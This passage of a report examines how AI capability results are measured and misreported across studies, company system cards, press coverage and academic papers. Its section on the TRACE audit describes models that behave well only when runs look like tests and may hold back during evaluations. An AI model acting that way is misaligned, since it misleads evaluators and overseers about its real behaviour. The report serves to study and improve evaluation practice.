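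This study avoids the two worst problems of the repeat study because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back a task. But it compares two models with each other, so it can't measure how much time either saves over working by hand. It also covers a single task on which progress is easy to measure, and models have improved fastest on that kind of work. The 1.8 figure is a promising first result from this method, but not yet a general estimate of how much better Fable 5 is for researchers.

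### How a finding about early 2025 lost its date

METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The summary "AI slows programmers down" leaves out these limits and was already too broad when METR published the trial in July 2025. By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up, and its *Progress Report* (2026) states that the newer data suggest a material acceleration.

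Even work that cited the update kept the original number. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that METR's follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". In fact, the estimate had gone from 19% longer to 18% shorter. METR may have contributed to the mistake by announcing "a speedup of -18%". It meant that the time had fallen by 18%, but a negative speedup is literally a slowdown. A reader who remembered the 19% slowdown could easily conclude that the estimate had barely changed.

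The finding about people's beliefs has held up better than the finding of a slowdown. Newer models don't make developers any better at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, so there is still good reason to distrust developers' reports of large time savings. But the trial doesn't show how large the error is now, or even whether developers overestimate or underestimate the savings. It studied 16 people using a model that Anthropic has since replaced many times, which is too little evidence to dismiss every gain reported in 2026.

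### How people judge a model's answers

A programmer who misjudges AI often wastes an hour. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a contract may act on a wrong answer, and they can usually judge it only by how it sounds.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The researchers measured the model's confidence using the probability it assigns to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

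They used two measures. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, 60% of which are right, and 50% confident in 40 others, half of which are right. The error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0, or 18 percentage points. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1.

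The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6, not much better than guessing. These readers were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too confident. The models had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers didn't get it from the explanations.

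In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Surer wording made people much more confident. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The wording in that experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the questions did not. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, and when they did change one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. In ordinary life they could have looked up the answer, so honest wording may be more useful to people who can check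 another source.

The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the answers were right only about 50–63% of the time. People used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident on these questions. The researchers also did the matching after the fact. People who used a system that was always honest about its confidence might learn to pay more attention to how confident it said it was.

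Honest wording also requires a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong and express that uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026) reported that models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

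### Which notices help

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of notice on 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?*. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources or no notice. The notices had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. The small size of the effect is a bigger problem than its disappearance, because a notice has to work before the user knows whether the answer is correct. People were also sceptical of medical answers regardless of the notice.

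Interviews for the same study suggest why percentages have so little effect. Some people took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One person assumed a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so users wouldn't need to.

A notice can also make things worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested showing uncertainty at different levels of detail and found that marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without helping them find its mistakes. Marking uncertainty about the relations between things in the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the notice as a replacement for checking. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting doubtful passages made people rely less on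 wrong answers but also reject more of the right ones.

There is better evidence that showing sources helps users, provided that they open them. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, although they still relied on it too much. Many people never open the sources, and unopened citations may do harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer saves the user a click, and in one fact-checking study this design led people to engage more with the evidence.

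*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence for interfaces that make people think before they accept the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Such interfaces can reduce overreliance, but they take effort to use, so they are easier to justify for a medical decision than for a gardening question.

Research also supports expressing uncertainty in plain words when they match the model's actual confidence in that answer. The wording needs testing, because a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that people's reactions to phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." depended heavily on the exact words. Putting the same phrase on every answer would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the benefit Steyvers and colleagues measured.

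These experiments tested notices about single answers, so they don't show whether a general warning below the chat window, or a failure rate from a benchmark, changes what people do. The confusion over percentages suggests that anyone publishing a failure rate should at least say what was counted. For example, "Wrong on about 3 in 100 of these questions when asked once" would have been harder to misreport than 92.4%.

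## What AI developers publish about their own models

Most people first hear what a new model can do from the company that sells it. The company usually publishes a short announcement and a much longer system card, which describes how the model was tested and what its abilities, risks and limits are. Journalists then work from one or both. A result can be accurate in the system card but misleading in the news, so the system card, the announcement and the coverage need to be judged separately.

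### The Firefox test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose time horizon METR could only put at 16 hours or more. Anthropic held it back from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

One of Mythos Preview's best-known results came from a test on the web browser Firefox. Anthropic gave the model crashes in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs from web pages. The model had to turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Full success meant running its own code and copying a secret file. Mythos Preview made five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash and fully succeeded in 72.4% of the 250 attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in two attempts, or 0.8%.

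The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the engine ran without the sandbox and other defences that limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

A score of 72.4% means that 181 of the 250 attempts succeeded. With five attempts per category, those successes must have come from at least 37 of the 50 categories, so the model evidently reached the same two flaws from many starting points. This skill is useful to an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works. But the score doesn't measure the share of Firefox flaws that the model can exploit. The usual margin of error for 250 attempts, about 5.5 points either way, is also far too small here, because a different set of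 flaws could produce a completely different score.

Mythos Preview did better without the two easy flaws than Opus 4.6 did with them, which is good evidence of a large improvement. Neither of Mythos Preview's percentages, with or without the flaws, is an estimate of its chance of breaking into an up-to-date browser whose defences are on.

Anthropic reported the missing defences, the two flaws and the 4.4% in its 244-page system card, so a careful reader had the information they needed. In its post on the model's security results, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had produced exploits "only two times out of several hundred attempts" and that Mythos Preview was "in a different league". It also mentioned that Mozilla had patched the flaws. The comparison was fair, but a count of successful attempts doesn't show how few flaws they relied on.

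The coverage was worse. Some commentators wrote that the model could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 72% of the time, without mentioning the missing defences or the two flaws. One also suggested that it could probably break out of any software meant to contain it, which Anthropic had not claimed. Critics complained that writers were treating advertising as fact, and some suspected that Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares to the public. Others replied that companies seldom advertise by publishing long lists of their product's faults. The critics' best evidence, the 4.4% figure, came from Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the system card was only advertising.

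### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mozilla used Mythos Preview on its own code, and according to The Decoder, the model found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues that April, up from a previous monthly record of 76. It found another 111 flaws internally, about a third of them with the model, which therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the month's fixes.

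Sceptics pointed out that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude on only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (Expert Insights, *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The counts of 271 and three can both be right, because one catalogue entry can cover many flaws that a company found itself.

The jump from 76 fixes to 423 reflects more than Mythos Preview's ability. Mozilla had also built software that lets an AI write and run test cases to confirm what it finds, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models. To isolate Mythos Preview's contribution, Mozilla would have to run an older model in the same software with the same budget. Anthropic had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so some of the ability to find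 flaws existed before Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion in its June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, which reached in April a level the trend would have predicted for around November. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Press reports often failed to distinguish between the two abilities. For example, eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* listed thousands of newly found flaws alongside a browser exploit as things the model "can do".

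### Choosing benchmarks and rivals

A developer can publish only true figures and still mislead by choosing which ones to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* counted 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. This variety makes releases hard to compare and gives a company plenty of results to choose from. It doesn't prove cherry-picking, because models have different purposes and developers have good reason to drop saturated tests.

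Suppose two models are equally good, and their scores on any benchmark differ by chance with a standard deviation of three points. If one developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the six most favourable, its model will appear to lead by about 1.8 points on average, even though every published score is correct.

Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives examples from 2024. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but has no proof. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, using a prompt that made it reason step by step. OpenAI had tested the other models without this prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others. The caption disclosed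 the prompt for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released better versions. One of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Chan had used both and still thought Claude 3 was slightly better, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right even though its comparison was poor.

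Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test of working with long texts that contain many distracting passages. Anthropic said it kept the result in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing the test out because people don't use long texts that way. This may well be true, but a developer that drops a test after a bad result should expect suspicion. It could avoid this by naming its benchmarks before it has the scores and explaining any later change.

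### Safety conclusions that go beyond the tests

Governments and the public also use the same documents to judge whether a model is dangerous, which gives a company reason to understate the model's abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers often conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability without explaining why the test results support this.

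OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of the work of making a biological weapon. Students did better with GPT-4 on three parts and experts did better on all five, but OpenAI reported no significant effect. Chan attributes this result to a statistical choice. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests and applied a correction that lowered the threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 1%. This correction guards against false alarms when somebody tests many unrelated ideas. Chan argues that these were five parts of one task, and that adding them together showed a significant benefit for the experts.

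A developer can also reach a correct conclusion with a weak argument. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence, which included a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

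### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the different kinds of tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures.

| Tasks | Period | Success without human help |
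|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| The same | October | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |

The first two rows are more useful to a manager planning work than any overall average. The manager could have an agent watch training runs and report problems, while assigning an engineer to the code that serves models. The breakdown also makes it harder to overclaim, because readers can see that the agent doesn't succeed at every part of the job.

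Average success rates can rise even when agents haven't improved, because researchers may change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the average is 52%. If they learn from experience and make 80% of the tasks monitoring, it rises to about 68%. OpenAI warned that such changes could have affected its own figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the rise since March could reflect both stronger models and better choices about what to hand over.

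The rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they probably overstate how well agents would do on all research work. To interpret them, a reader would need to know the number of tasks of each type, the consequences of a failure and the time people spent checking. An agent that misses a fault in an expensive training run may do more damage than one that writes broken serving code.

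Reported success rates also depend on how outcomes are judged. For OpenAI's September report, whose main title is also *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 100 tasks had 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes, this method would give a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI used an updated method in November, so its later figures may be less affected.

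The September report also contains a broad claim that goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the longest successful tasks described in the text took four to eight hours, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successes. The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions don't contradict the claim, but the evidence gives little support for the part about tasks that take a few days.

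Those interventions also affect how to read the low figures. If more than half of the successes involved help, then agents succeeded more than twice as often overall as they did alone. An engineer may find an agent useful for serving code even if it rarely finishes the job unaided. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, missed this distinction by reporting the 25% as evidence that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. The headline went further, saying they stumbled on "core software engineering", when the figure covered one specialised kind of code.

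Figures for how much researchers use agents are also easy to misread. In September, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. This figure measures running time rather than useful work, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI's interviews in November included complaints about poor research judgment and "AI slop".

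Outsiders can't check any of these success rates, because the tasks and transcripts are private. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are easier to check, because OpenAI included computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs and readers can see what went wrong with the rest in the public revision history. The Rundown AI found that, the day after release, this history listed three manuscripts withdrawn because of a sign error and corrections to fourteen others.

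### How Anthropic understated its acceleration

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster than it would be without AI, though not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

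The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to a factor of two and how uncertain Anthropic was. A reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. This underclaiming mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

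METR based its estimate on unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The result, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially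 uncertain. Even with access, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, because nobody could observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same year without AI.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. This summarizes the main estimate fairly, but omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which models had improved fastest in METR's own tests.

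### What readers can learn from redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. It quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

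METR could do this because its agreement gave it the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An earlier review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than all the reviews taken together, and outsiders couldn't tell.

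Readers can see from the November disclosure how much of the argument they can check, but not what the unpublished part would show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR considered the hidden evidence more informative than the public evidence. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public indicators support an acceleration anywhere from slight to nearly threefold, so a reader who settles on a figure near two has to rely partly on METR's judgment.

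### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic made the redactions partly for commercial reasons, since a rival could copy a successful training method. Preventing such copying is also a safety measure for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast. OpenAI likewise says it must balance openness against "the need to protect security and proprietary information". Security is a particularly good reason to withhold details of exploits, because publishing a flaw before the software's makers have fixed it would help attackers.

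Another reason is that companies release new models within weeks of each other, so a thorough report on one can be out of date by the time people read it. OpenAI calls its measurements of AI-assisted research preliminary and changed its method within three months. Early information is worth these drawbacks as long as the company recalculates the older figures, as OpenAI did for its comparison of March and October.

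These reasons can justify withholding data, methods and individual test items, but not vague or one-sided wording about results the company publishes. Anthropic could have written "close to two, and possibly more" in August without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

AI developers appear to be growing more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic survey that scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition also changed some questions and added companies, so not all of the fall comes from greater secrecy. The index doesn't assess whether a company's claims are accurate, so a developer could score well and still choose a misleading figure for its announcement.

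## An audit of 18,574 academic papers and the checklists for reporting

Academic researchers usually have no AI product to sell, but their papers can also mislead readers, often by making AI look weaker than it is. A study can take a year to run, write and publish, and companies release better models in the meantime. A doctor or official who reads only the abstract may then mistake a result about one old model for a result about AI in general.

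David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how common this is in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of papers that test language models. They registered their analysis plan publicly and list where they departed from it.

### How far behind the papers were

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or coding and reported a numerical result. The researchers could get the full text of only about a quarter of these.

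They scored each paper on Epoch AI's general index, where GPT-5 has 150 points:

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has 142 points, when GPT-5 was the best public model would have a gap of 8.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the typical paper's model was about ten months behind. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, because researchers moved to newer models more slowly than companies released them. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

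The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For papers without a date, the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Researchers who record dates may also choose better models, which could explain part of the difference. But 180 days is probably too short, because it roughly matches the usual wait between submission and publication, and researchers run their tests before they submit. The typical researcher was therefore probably less than ten months behind when running the test. Readers are further behind because they also wait for publication. If undated papers are treated as tested on the day they came out, the median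 gap is 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress.

### Older models, cheaper models and undisclosed settings

A paper can be out of date because it tested an old model. It can also test a cheap model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the same company offers a stronger one of about the same age, such as GPT-4o. It can also leave out the settings, so readers can't tell how much of the model's ability the test brought out. The audit reports these three problems separately.

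In about two-thirds of the scored papers, the audit attributes the whole gap to age. In the other 4,014, the company had a stronger model of about the same age, which was ahead by a median of 12.63 points. That median can't be negative, because the audit counts only stronger models. It is also sensitive to a single release date. Most of the cases compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose release dates in the audit's data are exactly 90 days apart, the most its rule allows. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it lowers the median to 8.54.

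The findings on settings are more reliable because they don't depend on an index or a guessed date. Of the 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools said whether the model had any, and about 1.2% gave every setting that applied. Readers need this information because two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, although an undisclosed setting isn't necessarily a bad one.

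The audit illustrates how weak choices could add up by applying nine downgrades to a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which reduce it to 9.9%. The result is poor evidence of the size of the effect, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also involved a change of model.

### Conclusions about AI in general

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, not just the models tested. DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled only about 42% of them this way, but it made mistakes. In a sample that Gringras and Salahshoor coded by hand, it caught about 75% of the general claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If x is the true share, then

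0.75x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.42

which makes x about 53%. The audit's own correction is more elaborate and gives nearly the same answer. Using only one coder's judgments, it would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder.

Some of these conclusions may be justified. A paper that tests ten leading models has better grounds for a general claim than one that tests a single cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a result from a model far behind the frontier can still be true. They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many results would change with a better model.

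The researchers had expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind than papers with positive ones. The difference was close to zero (−0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20), so the audit doesn't support the suspicion that critics of AI pick weak models. Using an old model still weakens negative conclusions more, because a better model can usually do what an old one can, but may also succeed where the old one failed. Testing old models and writing about "AI" therefore mostly understates what AI can do.

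### Overtaken forecasts

In 2022, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned that researchers trying to counter hype often cited the failures of older, weaker systems as if they applied to current ones. He argued that this underclaiming could damage the researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for the effects of systems that worked better than reported.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one of them in September 2026, with a proof that a computer has checked. Todd had put the chance of this happening by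 the end of 2027 at 7%.

Other reviews had less one-sided results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been slower than their own scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted. They first estimated actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, then at about 75%.

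| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI's survey, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's survey, OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |

In March 2026, Cotra withdrew her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon as too low and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR used harder tasks to estimate the time horizon of recent models at about one working week. Her second guess may turn out too high, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

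### Why a limit needs a date

A true statement about what AI can't do may be false a few months later. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. An undated claim that "AI can solve only 2% of these problems" would have misled almost everyone who read it later.

A paper needs to give the date of the test as well as the publication date, because the test may be a year older. The test date lets a reader work out which models have come out since and whether the result needs checking again. It also helps to identify the model when a paper says only "ChatGPT", a name that has covered many models. The audit treated such papers as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the dates to make a better guess lowered the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01.

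Low scores can also make a limit look more permanent than it is. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, which Todd admits he had not fully appreciated. A model that scores 2% is only four doublings from 32%.

### Model cards and STREAM

The model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the oldest of the proposed remedies. It is a short document that describes a model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. The idea spread widely. DeepSeek published a model card with its V4 Pro model in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer documents of the same kind, called system cards.

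Model cards gave developers a regular place to write about limits, but they leave the quality of the evidence to the developer. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Industrial AI Robustness Card* that such templates mostly describe what to document, with little on how to measure it. A developer can fill in the section on limits with "may make mistakes", which gives users nothing to act on. Developers' average transparency score fell in 2025 despite the spread of model cards.

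STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a more specific checklist for the parts of a model report on dangerous abilities. Its first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons risks. Under STREAM, developers should report what they tested, how they ran the test and how the results affected their decisions, in enough detail for an outside expert to review. This addresses the problem with OpenAI's early tests of GPT-4, where the company's conclusion depended on a statistical choice that most readers would have missed.

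Experts from AI companies were consulted on the STREAM standard, but that doesn't mean the companies have adopted it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and two colleagues, 2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so the comparison provides a baseline for later reports but can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

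### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the news site Executive Gov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to state their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far.

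A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with margins of error. As Executive Gov explains, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions, which Miller's error bars describe. NIST recommends a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

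*Best Practice* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already builds on the draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. It asks independent evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start and to check automatic grading against human judgment on a sample. If they adjust the prompts to get better results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Canada's ISED also wants evaluators to state what decision or use a test should inform.

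It is too early to tell whether any of this has improved published reports. The network's document still linked to NIST's draft in July, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results, where many of the misleading claims arise. It does mention one stronger rule, from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers' tests to be reproducible and to hold up outside test conditions.

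Both documents also focus on automatically scored tests. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers sent NIST their findings on how reliably agents repeat a success, which an average score doesn't show. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as a web search.

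### Restricted claims

Disclosing all of a test's settings doesn't help much if the model behaves differently outside the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, which produces a restricted claim instead of a score. The auditor compares how the model behaves in test-like conditions with how it behaves in conditions close to ordinary use, then decides which claims the evidence still supports.

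- "The model can do this" remains true for the conditions of the test, even if the model behaves differently elsewhere.
- "The model does this 5% of the time" becomes less certain. If the auditor knows whether testing raises or lowers the rate, the test still gives a limit in one direction.
- "The model does this less than 10% of the time" may be false in ordinary use if the model holds back during tests.
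- If a task exists only as a test, the auditor has no ordinary use to compare it with and should report that the question is open.

Averaging both kinds of run together would hide the difference in behavior between them. Suppose half of a tester's runs look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that behaves well only in the runs that look like tests averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both kinds.

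So far, the evidence that TRACE works comes from its inventors, who applied it to three incidents that companies had already made public. No developer appears to have published a restricted claim of this kind. Supporting one would take extra work, since someone has to build conditions that resemble ordinary use, but outsiders could do much of that work without access to a model's internals.

### The 13 items of VERSIO-AI

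Gringras and Salahshoor wrote a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for academic papers. Medicine already has reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI and for models that predict illness, but none was designed for the most common kind of paper in the audit, in which researchers give an ordinary chatbot a set of questions and count the right answers.

The audit describes a hypothetical paper that tests GPT-4o mini and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The table below fills in the checklist for such a paper, using invented details.

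| Item | What the paper should report | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 1* | Exact model version | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
| 2 | Provider and type of access | OpenAI, paid programming interface |
| 3 | Dates of the test | 2–6 March 2026 |
| 4 | Price or size tier, and why the researchers chose it | Small model, chosen for its low cost |
| 5* | Whether the claim is about the best AI, AI in common use or one tier | One tier |
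| 6 | What the researchers compared the model with | Five doctors reading the same cases |
| 7* | Whether reasoning was on | Not applicable, as the model has no reasoning mode |
| 8 | Amount of reasoning | Not applicable |
| 9 | Tools and web search | None |
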